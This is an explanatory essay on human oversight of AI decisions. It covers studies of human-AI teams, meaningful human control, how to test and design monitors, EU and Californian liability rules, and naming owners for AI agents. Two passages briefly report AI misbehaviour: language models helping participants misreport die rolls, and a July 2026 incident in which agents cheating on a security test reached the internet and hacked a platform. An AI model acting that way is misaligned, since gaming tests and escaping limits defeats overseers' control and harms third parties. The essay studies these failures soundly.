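Few studies directly compare ethical violations with and without a human monitor. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, write that even comparisons of fairness between people, AI and the two together "remain scarce". Their study comes close to comparing violations with and without a monitor, using 58,765 job openings at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database for people to contact about each opening. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 suggestions, which they can use or skip.

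Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. When recruiters skipped the suggestions, the ratio among the people they contacted was 0.813. If the system had automatically contacted its own top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.699. The ratio was closest to parity, at 0.854, when recruiters looked at the suggestions and then searched for themselves.

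This looks like a clear success for combining people and AI, but less so for monitoring. The ratio was 0.791 among the people recruiters picked from the AI's list, so their review made the selection fairer than the AI's own choice but less fair than an ordinary human search. The overall result was better only because of the searches recruiters did afterwards, where the ratio reached 0.876. A company that asks its recruiters only to approve or reject suggestions shouldn't expect the same benefit.

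The recruiters also chose when to use the suggestions, often based on how hard or unusual the job was. The AI's list was already slightly more balanced for the jobs where they used them (0.710), so some of the improvement may reflect the jobs instead of the method. A low ratio also can't be used to count unlawful decisions, because it doesn't identify which women, if any, a recruiter wrongly passed over.

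No study described here randomly assigned real decisions to either an AI alone or the same AI with a human monitor and then counted the violations. In child protection and bail, researchers had to simulate the AI working alone. Such an experiment is hard to run because the law often requires a human to decide in the settings where the results would matter most.

### What human-AI teams do on average

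Far more research measures how well people and AI perform a task together. In the best-known synthesis, published in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, $g$, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than the better of the two alone ($g=-0.23$).

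*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the two when the human was stronger ($g=0.46$) but underperformed it when the AI was stronger ($g=-0.54$). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the combinations showed losses in decision tasks and gains in content creation. It adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss, which might have suggested that people were learning to work with AI.

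The newest figures don't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations again beat humans alone ($g=0.53$) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone ($g=-0.35$). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen combination would beat the better solo performer about 40% of the time. Only 171 results allow this comparison, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Picking the higher of two noisy averages after the fact also slightly overstates how well the better solo performer does, which makes the benchmark harder to beat.

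These experiments measure speed, accuracy and quality, so they can't supply a value for $p$ or $d$. A team might write worse reports than the AI alone and still stop the AI from publishing a libel. But the experiments make it hard to defend the common assumption that a person who is worse than the AI at a decision can be relied on to improve it by having the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Their finding agrees with the child-protection trial, where the algorithm and the workers had different information.

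### AI that checks people

An AI system can also check decisions that a person makes first. Boredom won't make it less careful after hundreds of files, but it is useful only if it objects to misconduct. The models that misreported die rolls when Köbis and colleagues' participants asked them to would have been poor monitors of those participants.

AI-assisted review looks promising in courts. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court should first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares reviewers alone, reviewers with an AI tool and the tool alone on seven of these requirements. Reviewers alone were right 78% of the time about whether the debt was recent enough to sue over, compared with 88% for reviewers with the tool and 87% for the tool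 alone. The tool improved reviewers' accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points on six of the requirements and made almost no difference on the seventh.

Counting reviewers' errors comes close to counting violations, because a reviewer who misses a defect may let a creditor win a judgment it has no right to. On the age of the debt, the error rate fell from 22% to 12%. Assisted reviewers also did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, even though unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the tool on all of them. The exception was checking whether the creditor's request matched its original complaint, which the tool alone got right 93% of the time and assisted reviewers 91%. Assisted reviewers still tended to accept some of the tool's mistakes that people working alone would have avoided.

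AI could restrain people more strictly by removing the option to misbehave. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this mathematically as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Some people in the model are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do so. Nobody can tell which type the other person is. Each person acts through either an ordinary AI or a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and each can see which kind the other has chosen.

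Suppose that a player gets 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for being cheated. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. With moral AI, some can cooperate once conditional cooperators exceed a sixth of the population, because choosing the AI proves that they won't cheat. The technology therefore reduces wrongdoing at first.

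But selfish people can see who has given up the option to cheat, and they earn more by taking advantage of them. Ao and Wu assume that types who earn more become more common, so the share of cooperators and the demand for moral AI both shrink until nobody uses the AI. In this example, that happens when cooperators make up a sixth of the population, so a population that began with 30% cooperators would end up with about 17%.

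The outcome can change if people are free to refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. In one equilibrium, everybody then adopts a moral AI and selfish people gain no advantage, though other equilibria still favour them. The model isn't based on data, and a moral AI constrains its own user instead of monitoring anyone. Still, the model suggests that a safeguard could lower violations in a one-year trial and fail later if the people who adopt it lose out to those who don't.

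### Careless makers and extra decisions

So far the AI's own violation rate has stayed the same when a monitor arrives. But a developer that counts on her may release a worse system. Return to the monitor who stops 40% of violations and spoils 1% of acceptable outputs, and suppose that without her the developer would have released a system with a 10% violation rate. If her presence leads it to release one with a rate of 16%, the final rate is

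$$0.16(0.6)+0.84(0.01)\approx 10.4\%$$

which is worse than the original system with nobody watching. Her benefit disappears once the developer lets the rate rise above about 15.3%.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* gives a reason to expect something like this, arguing that oversight rules make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm. The argument is plausible, but it is about incentives and doesn't measure how much less careful anyone becomes. A monitor could also have the opposite effect, since a monitor's corrections show a developer where its system fails, but this only helps if the developer uses them. Jobindex didn't retrain its model during the 27 months that Kaya and Bogers studied, so its recruiters' choices couldn't make the suggestions fairer.

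A monitor may also make an organisation willing to automate more decisions. If the bank handles $N$ applications, the number of violations is

$$N\,[\,p(1-d)+(1-p)i\,]$$

With 1,000 applications a month, the unmonitored model produces 100 violations, a rate of 10%. Monitoring cuts the rate to 6.9%, but if it also reassures the bank enough to process 1,500 applications, the total rises to about 104. Monitoring lowers the total only if volume grows by less than about 45%.

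The child-welfare studies can't show how large this effect is, because the agencies investigated about the same share of reports with the tool as without it. Military targeting suggests it could be very large. A system that submits thousands of names for human approval can lead to more wrongful deaths than a slower staff that makes mistakes more often.

Whether the extra violations should count against the monitor depends on what would otherwise have happened to those cases. Suppose loan officers working alone would have handled the bank's additional 500 applications and wronged 8% of the applicants, or 40 people. The monitored model wrongs about 35, so moving those applications into the system means about five fewer people are wronged, even though the system's own total rises. But if an army strikes 500 additional buildings only because software made it possible to approve them, every wrongful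 strike among them is a violation that would not otherwise have happened.

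## How can responsibility be made to follow control?

When a bank cites its human monitor to justify making 500 more automated decisions a month, she must answer for more decisions and has less time to prevent harm from each one. The bank could give her more control, or the law could shift the blame and the cost to whoever already has control. Philosophers, designers and legislators have worked on both approaches.

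### Tracking and tracing

The best-known standard is "meaningful human control", which campaigners and governments demanded in the debate about autonomous weapons without explaining in detail what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that control is meaningful only if the system responds to human moral reasons (tracking) and its acts trace back to a person who understands them (tracing). On this account, having a person present isn't enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

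A system tracks a fact if it would register the fact when it is true and not when it is false, across a reasonable range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified its photographs well but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system must also track the relevant people's moral reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons changed. They can include designers and legislators as well as the operator.

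Uber's test car in Tempe failed the tracking condition fairly clearly. The relevant reason was that a car must not hit a pedestrian, and the relevant fact was that Elaine Herzberg was walking into its lane. The software never detected where she was heading, and it paused for one second before responding to an emergency because Uber wanted to avoid needless hard braking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operator as part of the system, so an attentive operator could have made up for the software's failure, but Rafaela Vasquez, who was operating the car, was looking down.

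Tracing is harder to judge. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one meets this requirement. A weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar may have happened at Uber. The company knew it had limited the software's braking and relied on the driver, while Vasquez knew watching the road was her job but may have come to trust the software after 73 rides.

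Uber's managers were surely in a position to understand both the danger and their responsibility for it, since they trained drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. If that is enough, the car met the tracing condition, which helps explain why the managers deserve blame. But the car may have failed the condition if someone must actually understand the danger and feel responsible for it, and that would help explain why nobody prevented the crash. Designers should aim for actual understanding, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards.

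Even full control doesn't guarantee good conduct. If a commander knowingly sends a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the commander has meaningful human control over it and is culpable for the result. Engineers can also sometimes satisfy the tracking condition without improving the machine, such as by giving automated cars their own lanes so they never meet cyclists.

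### What an effective monitor needs

Meaningful human control is a property of a whole system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for the individual monitor, which the loan officer could fail in different ways.

| Condition | What the monitor needs | How the loan officer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would prevent the harm | The model sends refusals before she sees them |
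| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and the remedy | The discrimination shows only in a comparison she never sees |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | Her mind wanders after hours of similar files |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how many files she clears |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible, so a monitor is effective if and only if she is responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an employer can't consistently blame a monitor for a harm while claiming she was powerless to stop it. Their view also implies that improving her position increases the blame she can deserve. For example, an officer who gets the comparison of thousands of applications and the time to read it can no longer say she couldn't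 have known.

Intentions can go wrong without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness. These duties may conflict when correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look less suitable. The Italian and German professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment said they would put their company's interests first in such a conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying oversight jobs could encourage better intentions. That may help a bored monitor, but the hiring manager needs somebody to separate her two duties or tell her which comes first.

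Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge their conditions require, because supervising a factory robot takes different abilities from checking university admissions. An inspector still has to decide whether a particular bank complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this. An inspector can work through a checklist, asking for example whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has warned the monitor about automation bias. Or researchers can watch monitors at work and measure how many errors they catch.

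Checklists are easy to apply, but a monitor can pass one and still be ineffective. For example, the students who checked circuit boards after a robot had inspected them might have passed, even though they missed defects. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

### What it takes to test a monitor

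Measuring performance is slow when errors are rare, so the tester has to plant some. If a monitor catches a share $d$ of $n$ planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

For a reviewer who catches 40% of planted errors, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 25 planted errors and 10 points with 100. A reviewer who checks 100 files a day, one of them planted, would need 100 working days to reach the smaller margin. By then the software may have changed, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. Pooling the results of several reviewers is faster but can hide a reviewer who catches none of the errors.

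Planted errors also help the monitor. If 1 file in 500 is naturally wrong, planting an error in one of every 100 makes errors six times as common, and people notice common errors more easily. The measured catch rate may hold only while the planting continues, which is a good reason to make the planting permanent. It takes about 1% of the reviewer's time, and the bank has to make sure no planted refusal reaches a real applicant.

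The method works only for errors with a known answer. A misread income has a correct value, but fairness has several definitions, and Langer and colleagues note that a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Planting single files also wouldn't show whether anyone at the bank would have noticed its seventy discriminatory refusals. To test that, the bank could plant a similar pattern across several thousand dummy applications and see whether its compliance staff find it.

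### Designing the job

A monitor needs at least one option that would prevent the harm. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work, "pseudo-options". But more options aren't always better. In the choice-restriction experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with a single option felt less responsible but performed better. Sterz and colleagues cite related research on software that gives a person a short list of answers, built to include the right one with at least a chosen probability. For certain tasks, people who had to pick from the list were more accurate. But if the list omits the right answer 5% of the time, a person who must pick from it will be wrong each of those times. That person needs a way to reject the list and pass the case to someone who can handle it.

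Giving the officer more time for each file is the most expensive remedy. Reading 1,000 files takes about 11 hours at forty seconds each and 67 hours at four minutes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could save time by selecting the outputs most in need of review, but a tool with the same blind spot as the model would skip the files the officer most needs to see. The bank could estimate how much the tool misses by having the officer also review a random sample of files.

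Extra time helps a reviewer more if she has something to compare the AI's output with. The evidence for this is fairly good but indirect, and comes mainly from child-welfare workers who had information their software lacked. Showing the reviewer the AI's answer only after she has recorded her own also helps keep her judgment independent. Doing this for every case gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

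Designers can also slow people's decisions down. In research that Sterz and colleagues cite, making people think about a case for some time before deciding partly offset the influence of the machine's answer, but it also made them less willing to accept the system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes building similar friction into AI agents. An agent would question a request, or ask a person to confirm it, when the request breaks no rule but seems doubtful in context. That could restore some of the resistance that Köbis and colleagues found in human helpers and mostly didn't find in GPT-4. This is still a proposal, with no tests of how often such an agent would object to harmless requests.

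Friction works best in small amounts, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. For irreversible actions they also recommend a steeper "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience between two people. Steepening the gradient seems doubtful advice, because they also explain that a steep gradient can keep the junior party from voicing a concern. Before an irreversible step, an agent or a junior employee should have narrower permissions and more freedom to object.

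A monitor who has the power to object may be afraid to use it. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can make monitors more attentive. But a monitor who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through because she doubts she can explain her decision. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described the same pressure. A bank could make the pressure more even by asking officers to justify a random sample of their acceptances as well as their overrides. It could also count both good and bad overrides, and discipline carelessness without punishing honest disagreement. Nobody seems to have measured how many more errors monitors would catch with such protection.

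Good records make it possible to judge all this afterwards. A log should show what the model recommended, what evidence was on the officer's screen, how long she had and what she did. A log that shows only this will make a moral crumple zone worse, because the person with the most detailed record will be the easiest to blame. It should also show who set her caseload, who chose the model's threshold and who received which warnings. At Minab, the analyst's note existed but never reached the commanders. Logs can also encourage defensive decisions, as they seemed to among Bernstein's radiologists.

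### Who pays, and for what

Legal rules can pressure the people who decide whether to pay for these measures. The rules differ in whom they burden and which behaviour they encourage.

| Rule | Who bears the burden | What it rewards | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer | Systems that people can oversee | Compensation for victims |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Choosing, training and supporting monitors | Compensation for victims |
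| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | Safe products, updates and good records | Wrongful refusals and purely financial losses |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Preparing for what the AI may do unprompted | Any new right to sue |
| Strict liability in general | Whoever the law names | Reducing harm by any means, including less use | A judgment about blame |
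| Vicarious liability | The employer | Careful hiring and supervision | Harm for which no employee was at fault |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, though Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness won't prevent the bias. When software identifies someone by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing. Separate checks matter because Cymek's second inspectors slackened only when they could see the first inspector's marks.

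The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. In the original loan example, the audit came a year after the bank began using its model, so a log kept only for the minimum period could have been incomplete by then. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may be kept for longer.

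These duties follow control quite well, because they fall on the organisations that build the system and set up the monitor's job. But in an amendment signed on 8 July 2026, the European Union postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank therefore has a reason to install its model early and avoid changing its design significantly.

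Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and thinks the amendment mainly provided more time. That time would be useful if the standard for human oversight required measuring how often overseers catch errors, at least where a missed error could ruin someone's life.

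#### Paying for defective software

Compensation comes from a different law, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a court may find it enough that a defect or a causal link is likely if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

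This could help a patient harmed by software that recommends the wrong insulin dose. Lawton and colleagues expected such a patient to sue the doctor instead. In the EU, the manufacturer will also be unable to reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the doctor should have caught the mistake, although it may recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital. And a company gains little by keeping poor records or hiding them, because a court will presume a defect if the company fails to obey an order to disclose evidence, as the law blog Product Law Perspective (2026) explains.

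The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. The bank's refused applicants would get nothing under it, and neither would a customer whose AI agent made a bad purchase. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand can still be liable for physical harm. The text published by the Council of the EU leaves other national laws in place, so the applicants and the customer can use those, but they usually have to prove fault. Manufacturers also have a defence, which member states can remove, if scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence covers almost exactly the unforeseeable behaviour that worried Matthias.

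A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new law. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

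#### Ruling out an excuse

California took a narrower approach with AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a rejected applicant sues a bank for discrimination, the bank can't argue that its model learned to discriminate without being designed to. Courts might have rejected that defense without the law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

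AB 316 leaves the other defences alone. The applicant must still prove her case, and the bank can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault. A company that can no longer blame the machine can therefore still blame the human monitor, who may have had little to do with the harm.

#### Liability without fault

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Suppose a vendor could spend $300,000 on tests that would prevent 40 injuries, each worth $10,000 in damages. If it must pay for every injury, the tests save it $400,000 in damages and it will run them. If it pays only when a patient can prove carelessness, and one in four can, the tests save it $100,000 and it will skip them. Strict liability also makes a company pay for the extra harm that comes from using a system more often, even when the company is careful. Under a fault rule, it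 mostly would not pay for that harm.

But strict liability that applies only to AI can encourage a worse alternative. In the illustrative figures for the bank, a monitored model wronged fewer applicants than an officer alone. If the bank had to compensate everyone the model wronged but only those whom officers wronged carelessly, it might go back to using officers alone. Strict liability also compensates people without establishing who deserves blame, as do the payments Crootof proposes for wartime accidents, so the law would still need a way to find out what went wrong.

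Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. The organisation that set the workload therefore pays, but a court generally has to find an employee at fault first. A hospital may pay for a doctor's mistake while the court still attributes the mistake to her. If she did nothing wrong, the hospital is not vicariously liable unless the law treats the AI itself as a kind of employee.

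### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals (described in Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). They ask how much risk a system poses and whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
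| High risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners of Pomeranians fix their dogs' mistakes and compensate anyone harmed, and owners of pit bulls also face closer regulation. Foxes and wolves have no owners, and people mostly tolerated foxes but tried to eliminate wolves. The comparison usefully separates how dangerous a system is from whether it has an owner, which people often confuse when debating "autonomous AI".

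The categories on the right are less convincing. Farrar's example of something close to a wolf is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Those agents had an obvious owner. If a system moved from the pit bull category to the wolf category when its developer lost control of it, the developer could escape liability through the same failure that made the system dangerous. The fox category has a similar problem, because an open model that a bank installs to score loans belongs, for that purpose, to the bank. A system is ownerless only if nobody can connect it with any developer or user, and regulators would do better to prevent such systems than to work out afterwards whom to sue.

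### One name for each agent

Some organisations name one human owner for each AI agent. Anyone the agent harms then has someone to call, colleagues know who can switch it off, and no one can assume that another team is looking after it. If the agent hands work to other agents, the same owner can answer for those too.

What the owner can control depends on how many agents she has. If she has 40 and each takes 200 actions a day, she has 3.6 seconds to review each action in an eight-hour day. Tomašev and colleagues point out that organisations still need to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee. An owner can't usefully monitor 40 agents, but she can still decide what they are for, limit their permissions, read incident reports and shut them down, and it is fair to blame her for neglecting those things. Blaming her for a single bad action that no reasonable limit would have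 prevented would make her a scapegoat.

Naming a person as responsible does not give her these powers. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, and assume this is enough. The EU code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sets a better example. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign separate responsibility for owning risks, overseeing them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

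A bank could name someone as an AI agent's owner only after she shows that she has the power to change its permissions and a budget to test it. Someone more senior should be responsible for giving her both, much as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company responsible for a self-driving car. When the owner leaves, the agent should stop running until someone else has agreed to take over as owner.

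### Volunteering to answer

Even with capable owners and good tests, some harms will come from faults that nobody could have foreseen. Kiener thinks a person can fill the resulting gap in responsibility by choosing to take responsibility, much as someone can give permission simply by consenting. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's idea that a commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever a weapon does. In his version, a person can make herself answerable for a harm after it happens without becoming guilty of it.

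The main objection to letting people volunteer to take responsibility is that doing so can't give them control or foresight they lacked when the harm occurred. It is hard to see what someone who lacked both could explain. Victims who want a culprit would get someone who had offered to take the blame, and a company might press a junior employee to volunteer so that the inquiry ends with her.

This is a good objection to volunteering for blame, but it is weaker against Kiener's proposal, because people can create new duties for themselves, as they do when they promise something. Suppose the bank had tested its model competently and nobody could have anticipated the bias behind the seventy refusals. Its chief executive could still commit to finding out what happened, telling the applicants and correcting the problem, and the applicants could then hold her to that. The same offer from the loan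 officer would be almost useless, because she can't order the comparison, retrain the model or reopen the seventy files.
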